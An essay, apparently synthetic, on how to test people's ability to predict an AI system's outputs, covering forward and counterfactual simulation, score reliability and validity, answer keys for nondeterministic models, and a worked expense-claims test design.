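# Testing How Well People Can Predict an AI System's Behavior

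## Prediction as a test of understanding

A person who understands an AI system should be able to predict what it will do with inputs they have never seen it handle. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make machine learning systems understandable to people, use this idea to test understanding. They show someone an input, ask them to predict the system's output, and compare the prediction with the actual output. This is usually called simulation, because the person has to run a rough copy of the system in their head.

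Two items about GPT-4 show the forms the test takes. GPT-4 is an OpenAI model that was state of the art in 2023 and is now several generations old. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) recorded its answers.

In one item, a person reads the question "Is it hard to get a BLT in Casablanca?" and predicts whether GPT-4 will answer yes or no. (A BLT is a bacon, lettuce and tomato sandwich.) GPT-4 answered yes.

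In the other item, the person now knows that GPT-4 said yes about the BLT and has to predict its answer to a changed question, "Is it hard to find pork belly in Casablanca?" GPT-4 answered no.

GPT-4 had explained its yes by pointing out that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where pork is uncommon, and that bacon is pork. Anyone who relied on that explanation would have wrongly predicted a second yes. Someone who knows a little about Morocco but has never used GPT-4 would probably also get the BLT item right and the pork belly item wrong, for reasons that have nothing to do with GPT-4.

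The BLT item is an example of *forward simulation*, which means predicting a system's output on a new input. The pork belly item is an example of *counterfactual prediction*, which means predicting the output on a changed input after seeing the original input and output. Papers often call this counterfactual simulation. The original question is the *starter input*. If the system answers the starter input and the changed input differently, as it did here, the case is a *flip*. The *target system* is the AI model, in a fixed version and setup, whose behavior people try to predict. The *overseer* is the person whose understanding is being tested, though papers also use the terms user, participant, rater or simulator.

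In both tasks the right answer is whatever the target system did, even if the system was wrong about the world. The dataset behind the BLT question marks "yes" as correct, and Chen and colleagues concede in a footnote that this may not be true of the real Casablanca, but that doesn't affect the scoring. People can easily slip into answering the question themselves instead of predicting the system's answer. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) described their language model to participants as a "robot" and explicitly told them to predict the robot's answer, whatever they themselves believed.

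### Where the two tasks come from

Both tasks go back to Doshi-Velez and Kim's *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017). They complained that researchers judged interpretability largely by a standard of "you'll know it when you see it". They wanted evidence, and they sorted the ways of getting it by how close each comes to real use. At one end, doctors make real diagnoses with the model's help. At the other, nobody takes part, and a formal property such as sparsity stands in for interpretability. Simulation falls in between, where ordinary people do a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one.

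In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must reproduce the model's output. Their counterfactual task differs from the pork belly item because the person edits the input. Given an explanation, an input and an output, the person must say what to change so that the model produces a different, desired output. Doshi-Velez and Kim also allowed for "related variants", and the task that most language-model studies now use is one of these.

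In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) switched to editing the inputs themselves and asking people to predict the result, arguing that this scales better than collecting creative responses. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) defines counterfactual simulation as this prediction task. The older task is still used. In *Rules or Weights?* (2026), the user changes the value of one attribute and succeeds if the AI's yes-or-no prediction changes. A questionnaire in *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) falls between the two. It tests people on a neural network that classifies clips of five consecutive student actions. Participants pick from a list the one change that would alter the network's prediction, such as removing a particular feature from the fourth action.

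The choice between asking people to edit inputs and asking them to predict outputs matters for more than convenience. A person who edits inputs freely can pass by knowing one reliable edit. If they know that adding the word "terrible" makes the classifier label any film review negative, they can flip every positive review without knowing anything else about the classifier. A person who predicts has to handle changes that someone else chose, including changes that don't affect the output. However, free editing is hard to pass by luck, while guessing gets a yes-or-no prediction right half the time. Prediction still seems to suit an overseer better, because an overseer doesn't choose which inputs arrive. From here on, "counterfactual prediction" refers to the prediction version.

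Doshi-Velez and Kim included explanations in both tasks because they wanted to evaluate explanations, but neither task needs one. A person can predict a system's behavior from experience with it, from its documentation, or from a general sense of how such systems go wrong. An explanation of the input being tested can even ruin a forward item. Hase and Bansal point out that LIME, a widely used method that lists which input features pushed a prediction one way or the other, also reports the predicted probability, which nearly reveals the answer.

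### What it takes to measure a person

People can feel informed about a system without being able to predict its behavior, so asking them whether they understand it can't replace testing their predictions, even though asking is much easier. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI*, surveyed 97 papers with user studies of explanations. They found positive effects on subjective understanding, meaning how well people said they understood, but mixed effects on objective understanding, which researchers measure with tasks such as forward simulation.

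A prediction task yields a percentage of correct answers. Whether that percentage measures understanding depends on several things that specialists in educational and psychological testing named long ago.

An *item* is one scored question, made up of an input, a target system and a set of possible answers. The *answer key* is the record of what the target system actually did. Unlike the key to a school exam, which comes from the subject matter and doesn't change, this key comes from running a particular version of a system and can go out of date. The pork belly key holds for GPT-4 as Chen and colleagues ran it in 2023. It isn't valid for scoring predictions about a current model, or even about GPT-4 with different instructions.

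A key also leaves open what counts as a good prediction when the output is a matter of degree. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), participants read a chatbot's system prompt (the standing instructions that shape how it behaves) and predicted how strongly it would show various personality traits. Their predictions correlated well with the measured traits (0.68, where 1 is perfect), but they consistently overestimated desirable traits by large margins and underestimated how sycophantic the chatbot would be. These participants would score well on telling higher trait levels from lower ones but badly on estimating how much sycophancy to expect, which is the skill an overseer needs to catch flattery.

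The *construct* is the attribute that the test is supposed to measure. Here it is predictive understanding, which is what a person knows about the target system that lets them anticipate its behavior. The BLT item could easily measure knowledge of Moroccan food instead, which is a different construct.

*Reliability* is the share of the differences between people's scores that would recur if they were tested again. Suppose one overseer scores higher than another on today's items. If the scores are reliable, the same overseer would lead by about the same amount on a fresh set of comparable items, or if both were retested a week later. If the order would change, the gap was mostly luck.

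*Validity* is how well the scores support a particular interpretation and use, so the same scores can be good evidence for one purpose and poor evidence for another. For example, they might show which of two dashboards helps people more but give no basis for deciding who may supervise a medical system alone. A reliable test is not necessarily valid, because a test full of BLT-like items could consistently rank people by how much they know about Morocco.

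An average accuracy from one experiment does not show how well any one person predicts. The average is 65% if everyone scores about 65%, but also if half the group scores 90% and the other half 40%. The difference matters a great deal to an organization choosing an overseer.

Looking up the individual scores behind the average does not fix this if each person answered only a few items. On a test of 16 yes-or-no items, someone who tosses a coin for every answer has about a one in ten chance of getting 11 or more right. Eleven out of 16 is 69%, close to the average that Hase and Bansal's users reached on forward items before seeing any explanations. That experiment gave each user 16 or 32 items per test and reported results by explanation method. Those averages pool more than a thousand responses, so they can be informative about the group even where one person's 16 answers are very weak evidence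 about that person.

The score also depends on which items the person was given. A score of 70% on easy items may reflect less understanding than 55% on hard ones. Item response theory addresses this with statistical models that place item difficulty and personal ability on a common scale.

### People, explanations and systems

The results of a large prediction study can be put in a table where each row records who made the prediction, the item, the target system that produced the answer, the explanation the person saw, if any, and whether the prediction was right. Grouping the rows by person compares people, grouping them by explanation compares explanation methods, and grouping them by target system shows which systems are easier to predict. The same data can be used for all three comparisons, but a study that is good for one can be nearly useless for another.

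The June 2026 study by Hong and Roth tested prediction without human participants, so its results don't show whether people understand the models involved. A language model, GPT-5-mini, predicted how three smaller models would answer 1,204 follow-up questions about Wikipedia passages. When GPT-5-mini could read the target model's step-by-step reasoning about the starter question, its exact-match accuracy on the follow-up rose by 18 to 24 percentage points, with the largest gain for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and the smallest for Mistral-7B-Instruct. When it saw only the most important word in the input, its accuracy changed by at most about one point.

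In Hong and Roth's results, how much an explanation helped depended on the predictor. Quoting the most influential sentence in the passage raised GPT-5-mini's accuracy in predicting the Llama model by 16.9 points, while the same explanations raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 3.9 points. The benefit presumably depends on the predictor when people make the predictions, too.

Most human studies so far have been about explanation methods. Rong and colleagues summarized the 97 papers in their survey under three research questions. Two concern the effects of explanations, or of different explanations, and the third concerns other influences. The survey only included studies that used explainable models or techniques, which accounts for some of this emphasis. Still, the experiments by Hase and Bansal and by Chen and colleagues were also about explanation methods.

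In a study of explanation methods, differences between people are a nuisance. Chen and colleagues worried that annotators would reason differently from one another, so they made the task as uniform as they could. Annotators had to get at least 9 of 11 questions right on a qualification exam, and three people judged each item. They told annotators to judge what the explanation logically implied about the changed question, and to set an item aside if it implied nothing. This design is sensible for measuring how much an explanation conveys. A test of overseers needs nearly the opposite, because it has to preserve and explain the differences between people, and this design screens out weak performers and gives everyone else the same procedure to follow.

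The main focus here is measuring how well people predict an AI system's behavior. Comparisons between explanations, and between the systems being predicted, are covered where they affect how a person's score can be interpreted.

### Who needs such a score

The clearest reason to measure how well each person can predict a system is to choose who will supervise it. Suppose a hospital is introducing an AI tool that sorts incoming scans by urgency, and five radiologists could take charge of it. The hospital wants to know which of them can tell when the tool will go wrong, and being good at reading scans does not guarantee that ability. It therefore needs a prediction score for each radiologist, precise enough to show real differences between them.

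Researchers who build explanation tools want to know whether people predict a system's behavior better with the tool than without it. They do not need precise individual scores because they can average over many participants. But they cannot accept scores that rise for reasons other than better understanding of the system.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, requires providers to supply these systems in a way that enables overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system (consolidated text of 27 July 2026, available as the European Commission's *Article 14*). Overseers must also be able to watch for anomalies and "unexpected performance", and to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Watching for "unexpected performance" comes close to the subject of prediction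 tests, since overseers need some expectation of what the system would normally do to notice when it does something else.

As a companion to Article 14, the European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers, the organizations that use the system, to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". Article 14 is about whether the system and its interface make understanding possible, which calls for comparing tools and designs, while Article 26 calls for assessing the particular people assigned. Neither article prescribes a test or a pass mark, so a prediction score could at most be one piece of evidence that someone has met the requirement.

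Neither duty applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets a start date of 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by the EU product laws in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The regulation also softened a broader duty on AI literacy. Providers and deployers of AI systems used to have to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, and now they have to take measures to support the development of that literacy. Articles 14 and 26 are therefore a stronger basis for requiring evidence that an overseer understands a system.

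## Deciding what the score is meant to show

Suppose a company uses a language model to approve or refuse employees' expense claims under a written policy. The model makes the right decision on 80% of ordinary claims. Several supervisors oversee it, and the company plans a 40-item test of how well each can predict its decisions. Any organization that wants such a test faces the same choices.

If one supervisor scores 30 out of 40 and another scores 24, the company needs to know what the first can do that the second can't. The answer depends on decisions the company makes before anyone writes an item.

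### The system, the inputs and the people

The company's target system is a particular model with a prompt that contains the expense policy. Replacing the model can change where the mistakes occur. In *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) sorted 4,900 school mathematics problems by the skill each one requires, then looked for skills where a model gets at least a third of the problems wrong. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such skills and GPT-4o had one. Someone who had learned the older model's five weak skills would have been wrong about at least four of them in the newer model.

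The choice of inputs can change a score just as much. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) gives an example with two imaginary models. One can do only arithmetic. The other can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. A user might sensibly give the first model only arithmetic problems but trust the second with all of mathematics. The second model is more capable, yet it makes more mistakes in use because the user also gives it problems it can't solve.

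A supervisor's score depends on the mix of inputs in the same way. If *c*(*x*) is the chance that a supervisor predicts correctly on a claim of type *x*, the test estimates the sum of *w*(*x*)·*c*(*x*) over all types, where *w*(*x*) is the share of the test given to that type. A supervisor who is right on 90% of domestic claims and 40% of foreign-currency claims has an expected score of 85% if nine claims in ten are domestic, but 65% if the test is split evenly between the two types. The first figure describes an ordinary week and the second gives more weight to a known weakness, so the company has to decide which it wants.

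The company also has to decide who the test is for and what they may use while taking it. Stringham and colleagues first tried crowdworkers, but they trusted only two of the six people in a pilot to have understood the task. They recruited doctoral students in language processing and their friends instead, whose scores may not show how well expense supervisors would do. The company's supervisors can look up the policy at work, so they should have it during the test. Otherwise the test would partly measure how well they remember spending limits.

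### What people predict

An employee claims €70 for a dinner. The usual limit is €50, but the policy allows €80 when clients attend, and the employee wrote in a note that two clients were there. The model refuses the claim anyway.

Suppose a model that reviews expense claims will wrongly refuse a claim for a client dinner over €50. Participants could predict its exact answer, "refuse", or whether it will be right. If the model could also request a receipt or pass the claim to a human, participants could predict its next action. They could also predict a rate, such as how many of the next 100 claims for client dinners over €50 the model will refuse.

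These questions measure different things. A supervisor who has misread the policy may correctly predict the refusal while believing that it is the right decision. To predict whether the model will be correct, a supervisor has to know both the policy and the model, and a wrong answer doesn't show which knowledge is missing. Asking supervisors to predict the decision separates the two better, especially if they also record what they would have decided. Stringham and colleagues asked people whether they would use the AI for a question, wouldn't use it, or were uncertain. The answers also depend on attitude to risk, because two people who both think the AI has a 60% chance of being right may choose differently.

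Rates need special care because someone can know the average rate and still fail to predict single cases. A supervisor who knows that the model is right on 80% of ordinary claims can accurately predict that it will get about 80 of the next 100 right. But if asked about those claims one at a time, with nothing else to go on, they would say "right" every time and miss all 20 or so mistakes.

*A GPT-4 Capability Forecasting Challenge* (Carlini, 2023) is a game that tests people on single cases. Players give the probability that GPT-4 will answer a question correctly. The game scores them by log loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. A player who always says 50% gets 0.69. In the expense example, a supervisor who always says 80% would average about 0.50 on ordinary claims without being able to tell a good decision from a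 bad one.

Carlini's players did much worse than either. Their average loss is above 0.69 on 26 of the 28 questions listed on Carlini's results page, with a mean of about 1.40. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes the same players as marginally better than chance. Both can be true, because log loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so players can favor the correct side more than half the time and still score worse than if they had always answered 50%. Carlini also asked readers to send in questions that reveal surprising strengths or weaknesses, so the game was probably harder than predicting GPT-4 in everyday use.

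More detailed knowledge can fail on individual cases too. Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people descriptions of a model's strengths and weaknesses and tested them before and after on the same 20 questions. Eighteen improved overall, but accuracy fell from 64% to 12% on questions about moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on questions about machine learning. Participants seem to have applied the descriptions to questions they didn't fit, though the figures for individual topics are rough because there were so few people and questions. At the expense company, a supervisor may know that the model struggles with client dinners and still not recognize an unusual claim as one.

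### Does good prediction show understanding?

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) argues that someone who has worked out a model's rules can use them to predict its output on new inputs. One model in the experiments distinguished huskies from wolves by the background of the photograph. A person who noticed this could predict the model's mistakes when either animal appeared against the other's usual background, while a dog expert who hadn't noticed would expect correct answers.

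Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) give prediction a smaller role in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*. They divide understanding into six groups of abilities: recognizing what an output refers to, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting behavior, intervening to change it, explaining it, and designing such a system. Different people need different abilities. In their example of a hiring system, a rejected applicant who suspects discrimination needs to assess one output. An auditor also needs to predict whether the system will stay fair, and a developer who has to fix the system needs to intervene.

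*In Terms of Explainability* (2026) builds on this account with a stricter definition, under which people understand something if and only if they have one or more of these abilities. Good prediction would then be enough on its own to count as understanding, which seems too generous. A supervisor who had memorized 5,000 past claims and the model's decision on each would score 100% on a test drawn from those claims, perhaps without knowing why the model decided any of them as it did.

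Speith and colleagues accept that people can learn to predict from inputs and outputs alone, and that a lucky guesser can look competent when a system has few possible outputs. They suggest asking for predictions on a range of counterfactual cases. New claims would expose the supervisor who had only memorized old ones, but the claims also need to be varied. Another supervisor may have noticed that the model refuses most claims from the sales team, without realizing that it does so because salespeople file so many client dinners. That shortcut would work on new claims from the same company, but it would fail if the test moved a client dinner from sales to the accounts department and changed nothing else.

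Varying the test items makes a high score stronger evidence that someone understands the model, but not proof. After years of experience, someone might predict the model well on every kind of claim and still be unable to say how it works. That would matter much less for deciding which claims to check than for repairing the model.

The opposite case is an engineer who knows how the model works but can't compute its output. Colin and colleagues point out that someone given all of a classifier's parameters would have complete information in a form too complex to use. The engineer could describe every step between the claim and the decision and still need a computer to do the arithmetic. A low score would correctly show that the engineer can't anticipate the model, but it wouldn't show that they don't know how it works. Testing with new items wouldn't solve this problem. Speith and colleagues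 concede that people can understand something without being able to show it, but argue that many practical purposes require that ability anyway.

I think a high score on new and varied items supports the modest claim that an overseer can anticipate the model's decisions. Showing that the overseer can also explain or repair the model requires other evidence.

### Fact, simulation and articulation questions

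Other kinds of questions can provide that evidence. In *Spotting (and Missing) Algorithmic Bias*, Verheyden, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined three kinds in a test for users of FairAware, a dashboard that shows how fairly a job recommendation algorithm treats different groups. The dashboard reports four fairness measures and combines them into an overall score, using weights that the user can change. The participants were 35 human resources employees and 35 job seekers.

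Fact questions test whether people know the terms. One asked what an impact ratio of 0.75 means (the disadvantaged group gets job suggestions at 75% of the rate of the privileged group). Simulation questions ask what the system will do. One asked what would happen to an overall score of 77% if the gap between one group's suggestion rate and the average went from 1.3% to −20%. Articulation questions ask for an explanation in the participant's own words. One asked what an overall score of 78% means and how the dashboard calculates it. Answers to that question earned half a mark for each of four points, including that higher is better and that the measures have weights, and lost half a mark for incorrect information.

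Verheyden and colleagues found no validated test they could use, so they wrote nine items based on earlier studies and used a pilot to adjust the difficulty. Multiple-choice items had at least four options plus "I don't know". Two researchers independently scored a tenth of the written answers and agreed well (a weighted kappa of 0.73, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance-level agreement). One of them then scored the rest.

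Fact questions carried 16% of the marks, simulation 36% and articulation 48%, which followed a rule that no type should exceed half. But one of the two "fact" questions asked people to explain two fairness measures in their own words. If that counts as articulation, articulation's share rises to 56%. The simulation questions were about the dashboard's calculations and graphs, so a high score wouldn't show that someone could predict which jobs the algorithm suggests.

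Test scores were low, with a median of 39.6% before participants used the dashboard for its main tasks and 43.2% afterwards. People's ratings of their own understanding of the tool correlated only weakly with their test scores (0.26). In the main task, 42 of the 70 participants correctly identified the most disadvantaged group for an attribute they chose. Time spent on the task predicted who would succeed, but test scores didn't. Verheyden and colleagues suggest that the dashboard makes the worst-scoring groups so easy to see that people can find them without understanding the measures.

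The type of question made a large difference even when the subject was the same, so multiple-choice questions and requests for an explanation can't safely replace each other. Before the tasks, 40 people chose the right definition of the impact ratio, but 16 of them scored zero when asked to explain it, even though the multiple-choice options were still on the screen. Of the 30 who hadn't chosen the right definition, 11 got full marks for their explanation. The explanation was easier in one respect, because people could get full marks without interpreting the number 0.75.

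In the expense example, a fact question might cover the meal limit when clients attend. A wrong answer can reveal a gap in knowledge that explains several wrong predictions, but a supervisor could know every limit and still not know when the model fails to apply them. A simulation question tests that knowledge directly, and people who know how the model tends to behave can get credit even if they find its behavior hard to describe.

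Articulation questions show why someone made a prediction. Suppose two supervisors both expect the model to refuse the €70 client dinner. One thinks the model refuses every dinner over €50, while the other thinks it overlooks information in the employee's note. Asking them to explain would reveal the difference immediately. A prediction item could reveal it only if someone thought to move the client information from the note to a separate field on the form. But articulation questions also reward fluent and confident writing. Verheyden and colleagues describe participants who gave otherwise insightful answers but lost marks through hesitancy.

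### One ability or several?

When we add up the marks on a test, we assume that the items measure roughly the same thing. That may be false even if every item requires a prediction. One supervisor might know what the model usually does but not which changes would alter its decision. Another might predict this model well but a different one badly.

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) addressed a similar question, whether the ability to work with AI is separate from the ability to work alone. They analyzed 11,008 answers from 667 people who answered questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then with a language model. They fitted one statistical model with a single ability per person and another with separate abilities for working alone and working with AI. The two-ability model was clearly better at predicting answers left out of the fitting,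 by 50.9 points of log predictive density with a standard error of 10.2.

The ability to solve problems alone and the ability to work with AI had a correlation of 0.64 in the group where Riedl and Weidmann could measure solo ability most precisely. Even at the top of its uncertainty range, 0.79, the correlation leaves about 38% of the variation in the ability to work with AI unexplained (1 − 0.79²). People whose prompts showed more awareness of what the AI knew worked better with it, but they were no better at solving problems alone. This suggests that understanding an AI system is partly separate from general problem-solving, though Riedl and Weidmann didn't ask anyone to predict an output. Each person worked with only one of two models, so the data can't show whether the skill carries over from one model to another.

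A prediction score may not carry over fully from one system to another. Vafa and colleagues asked people how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, before and after showing them its answer to another question. They used 18,480 of these judgments to train a model of how people generalize, then compared its predictions with the real answers of eight language models. GPT-4 had the best fit of the eight when a user would rely on a model at 50% confidence, but the worst when the user required 99%. The differences at 99% were small (0.379 for GPT-4 against 0.392 for the best), but they suggest that the same habits of generalizing can suit one system better than another.

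Some of what does carry over may be a general tendency to defer to AI rather than understanding. Riedl and Weidmann also analyzed an earlier experiment in which people received AI advice without a conversation. People varied widely in how readily they deferred to the AI, and Riedl and Weidmann expect people's accuracy to change with the AI's error rate. A supervisor who always expects the system to be right would score 95% on a system that is right 95% of the time and 60% on one that is right 60% of the time, without knowing anything about either.

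To find out, researchers would need the same people to predict at least two systems on the same inputs, with enough forward and counterfactual items for each system. They could then fit models that give each person a single ability, a separate ability for each system, or a separate ability for each task, and see which model best predicts held-out answers. If people's abilities on the two systems correlate almost perfectly after allowing for measurement error, one score would be enough for both. A moderate correlation would suggest a general skill plus knowledge of each system. People should also answer the underlying questions themselves, since knowing the expense policy would help them predict both systems.

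The most informative test items would be those on which the two systems disagree. If one approves a claim and the other refuses it, a supervisor who makes the same prediction for both will be right about only one. Only someone who knows how the systems differ can reliably do better. Researchers could also train people on one system and test them on both, to see how much of what they learn applies to the other. Until a company has such data, it should treat a score as evidence about only the system tested.

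### A blueprint for the expense-claims test

The company wants to measure how well a supervisor with the policy at hand can predict whether this model, with its current prompt, will approve or refuse the kinds of claims the company receives. This is narrower than general AI literacy and different from how well supervisors say they understand the model.

A blueprint uses that definition to set how many items of each kind the test includes. The company starts with the share of claims that depend on each part of the policy, then adds extra items on written justifications because a wrong approval there could be expensive, even though they are rare.

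| Content area | Forward simulation | Counterfactual prediction | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Amounts and spending limits | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Receipts and missing documents | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| What counts as a business expense | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Dates and deadlines | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Employees' written justifications | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Total | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The €70 dinner would be a forward item under written justifications, because the exception depends on the employee's note. In a counterfactual item, participants could see the model's refusal and predict what it would have decided if the dinner had cost €45. The even split between the two tasks is a judgment the company could change. The company still has to decide how many items should be expense claims that the model gets wrong.

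All 40 items ask for the model's decision. The company could add a few fact and articulation questions to find out why a supervisor predicts badly, but it should report those scores separately. Otherwise, a supervisor could offset poor predictions of the model's decisions by explaining the policy well.

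## Writing items about new inputs

The blueprint for the expense-claims test includes 20 forward items, each a claim the supervisors haven't seen. Using old claims from the company's files, with the model's decisions hidden, would create two problems. The model might decide some of them differently if it processed them again. And a supervisor who knew the policy but nothing about the model would predict about 16 of the 20 decisions correctly, because the model makes the right decision on 80% of ordinary claims.

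In a better but slower procedure, the company freezes the model, samples claims, runs the model on each claim several times and sets the answer key. It then chooses the test items and any learning examples, writes the response format and pilots the test.

### Freezing the model and running it repeatedly

Freezing the model means fixing and recording everything that could affect a decision: the model version, the full prompt, the settings, any tools the model can use, and the form in which it receives claims.

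The company then draws recent claims at random within each content area of the blueprint. If someone picked them by hand, they might choose the surprising ones and make the test harder than the job. The company should draw many more than 20, because later steps will rule some out, and exclude claims that any of the supervisors handled.

Even a frozen model can make the same claim true on one run and false on another. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually choosing each at random according to its probability. Outputs often vary even at a "temperature" of 0, a setting that should remove the randomness by making the model always take the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times at temperature 0 produced 80 different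 texts. All 1,000 outputs were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

The cause was how busy the server was. A server processes requests in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer mattered, all 1,000 texts were identical. The rewritten code took 42 seconds on a test workload that normally took 26. A company can use this fix only if it runs the model itself. Customers of hosted models may not even be able to set the temperature comparably across models. *Same Feedback, Different Answer* (Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi, 2026) tested eight frontier models at each provider's default settings because the interfaces had no common temperature control.

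How much a model's answers vary between runs depends heavily on the task. *PHREEQC-MCQ-200* (2026) reports four runs of GPT-5.1 with tools on 200 multiple-choice questions about using a scientific simulator. The model was right every time on 42 questions, wrong every time on 40, and right on only some runs for the other 118. It may also have chosen different wrong options on some of the 40, so at most 41% of the questions had a single stable answer. By contrast, the three language models in *When Stability Fails* (2026) typically gave identical outputs on repeated runs when selecting genes that met a statistical cutoff, though the outputs were often wrong. The company therefore has to measure stability on its own claims.

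Predictions of open-ended outputs are even harder to mark than predictions of approve-or-refuse decisions, where disagreement between runs is at least easy to count. Bagal and colleagues repeatedly asked Claude Opus 4.8 for the main themes in the same 1,000 customer comments, and on average two runs shared about a quarter of their themes. It would be unfair to mark a prediction of such a list against a single run.

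### Choosing an answer key for random outputs

Suppose the model gives its most common answer in 95% of runs on half the items and in 65% of runs on the other half. A perfect supervisor would always predict the most common answer. If the company scored those predictions against a single fresh run of each item, the supervisor's expected score would be 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 65% = 80%. No training could raise it further, so a score of 76% would be close to the best possible.

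A *majority key* counts the most common answer as correct, so a perfect supervisor scores 100%. It is simple to explain and works well when answers are stable. But it treats an answer the model gives 65% of the time like one it gives 95% of the time, so a supervisor gets no credit for knowing that a claim could go either way. The key can also be wrong if the company runs the model too few times. If the model gives one of two answers 65% of the time, the other answer will still come up more often in about 24% of five-run samples.

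A *probability key* records how often the model gives each answer, and supervisors try to estimate that frequency. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of yes-or-no questions, obtained its key without repeated runs. It divided the probability that the model would begin its answer with a word like "yes" by the total probability of words like "yes" or "no". This was possible because the benchmark used two small open models. Many hosted services don't reveal these probabilities. If a model writes out its reasoning before it decides, the probability of the final word also depends on the reasoning it wrote on that run. So the expense company would probably have to count decisions over many runs.

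The company could also drop unstable items, but that would remove half the test in the example above and leave at most 82 of the 200 questions in *PHREEQC-MCQ-200*. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that models are less sensitive to numerical variation when their token probabilities are close to 0 or 1. Dropping unstable items would therefore mostly remove claims where the model's probabilities are nearer the middle, and those may be the claims that most need a human check. A score on the remaining items would measure only how well someone predicts the model's stable decisions.

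The company should record the share of runs that ended in each decision, whichever key it prefers. It can derive a majority key from those shares later, but not the reverse.

### Four controls

Once the company has the key, it can choose which claims to use. Hase and Bansal combined four controls in their forward test, each of which removes a particular fault. Their participants studied 16 examples with the true label and the classifier's prediction, then predicted the classifier's output on new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations added and predicted the outputs for the same new inputs again.

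The explained examples and the test inputs were different. Hase and Bansal point to three earlier studies that used the same cases for both, which let people find the answer in the explanation.

The predictions people made before seeing the explanations were a baseline. Without them, nobody could tell how much of a final score of 75% came from the explanations rather than from the plain examples or common sense.

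Hase and Bansal also balanced the inputs by whether the classifier was right. Their film-review classifier was right about 81% of the time, so on ordinary reviews a person could score about 81% just by judging whether each review was favorable. They used equal numbers of favorable and unfavorable reviews, and the classifier had labeled half of each correctly. On this set, a person who always gives the true answer scores 50%, and so does a person who always says "positive".

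Finally, participants had to answer every item. If people can skip items, an explanation method that covers only a few cases can look excellent. A test of supervisors that allowed skipping would have the same problem, because someone who answered five easy claims correctly and skipped 15 hard ones could score 100%.

Colin and colleagues criticized the baseline in this design because everyone made predictions on the same items, first without explanations and then with them, so some of the improvement could come from practice. Colin's team instead assigned different people to each condition. One group saw heat maps that had nothing to do with the classifier, in case having something extra to look at made people pay more attention.

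The expense company is comparing people, so it doesn't need a round with explanations, but it does need to decide whether to show learning examples. The test measures what supervisors already know about the model, and if it includes examples, it also measures how quickly people learn from them. The company may want to measure this if it is choosing someone to supervise a new system.

If the company includes examples, everyone should get the same ones and be able to look back at them. Hase and Bansal didn't let participants look back, and some found it hard to remember what they had learned. Colin and colleagues kept the examples on view during the test. They also removed the true labels, which they thought served no purpose and could bias people.

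The examples shouldn't resemble the test items too closely. Mills and colleagues built their questions from templates with five blanks, each with 15 possible phrases, and reserved some phrases for the test questions. A predictor therefore couldn't succeed just by averaging the answers to similar questions. The expense company could similarly leave one kind of supplier or one country out of the examples.

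### How an explanation gives away the answer

An explanation can reveal the output without showing how the system works. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) describe a "Trojan explanation" that highlights the first word of the input when the output is 0 and the second word when it is 1. Anyone who sees the explanation during the test and notices the pattern will score 100%, even if they don't know why the system chose that output.

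Honest explanations can also leak the answer. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the example of a multiple-choice question about what might happen to marathon runners who push themselves too hard. The options are passing out, death and exhaustion, and the model's explanation is that someone who runs too hard is "likely to be exhausted", which leaves little to predict. To measure how common this is, they tested whether a language model could identify the answer from the explanation alone. For explanations written by people, it succeeded about 85% of the time on a dataset of common-sense questions and about 97% on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another.

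Hase and colleagues tried to correct for leaking because they didn't think it made an explanation bad. They sorted items by whether the explanation leaked the answer, calculated the simulation gain (accuracy with the explanation minus accuracy without it) in each group, and averaged the two gains equally. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) repeats an objection that this averaging can fail when leaks are frequent. The problem is worse for one person's score. If 97% of explanations leak, a 20-item test has on average fewer than one item without a leak, and half of the adjusted score would depend on that item.

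Hiding explanations during the test is much safer. In Pruthi and colleagues' illustration, a student studies past applications to a graduate program, along with the committee's decisions and reasons, then predicts its decisions on new applications without seeing any reasons. Supervisors could likewise learn from explained expense decisions, but each test claim should appear on its own. At work they might see the model's reasons beside every decision, but they would also see the decision itself.

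### What balancing costs

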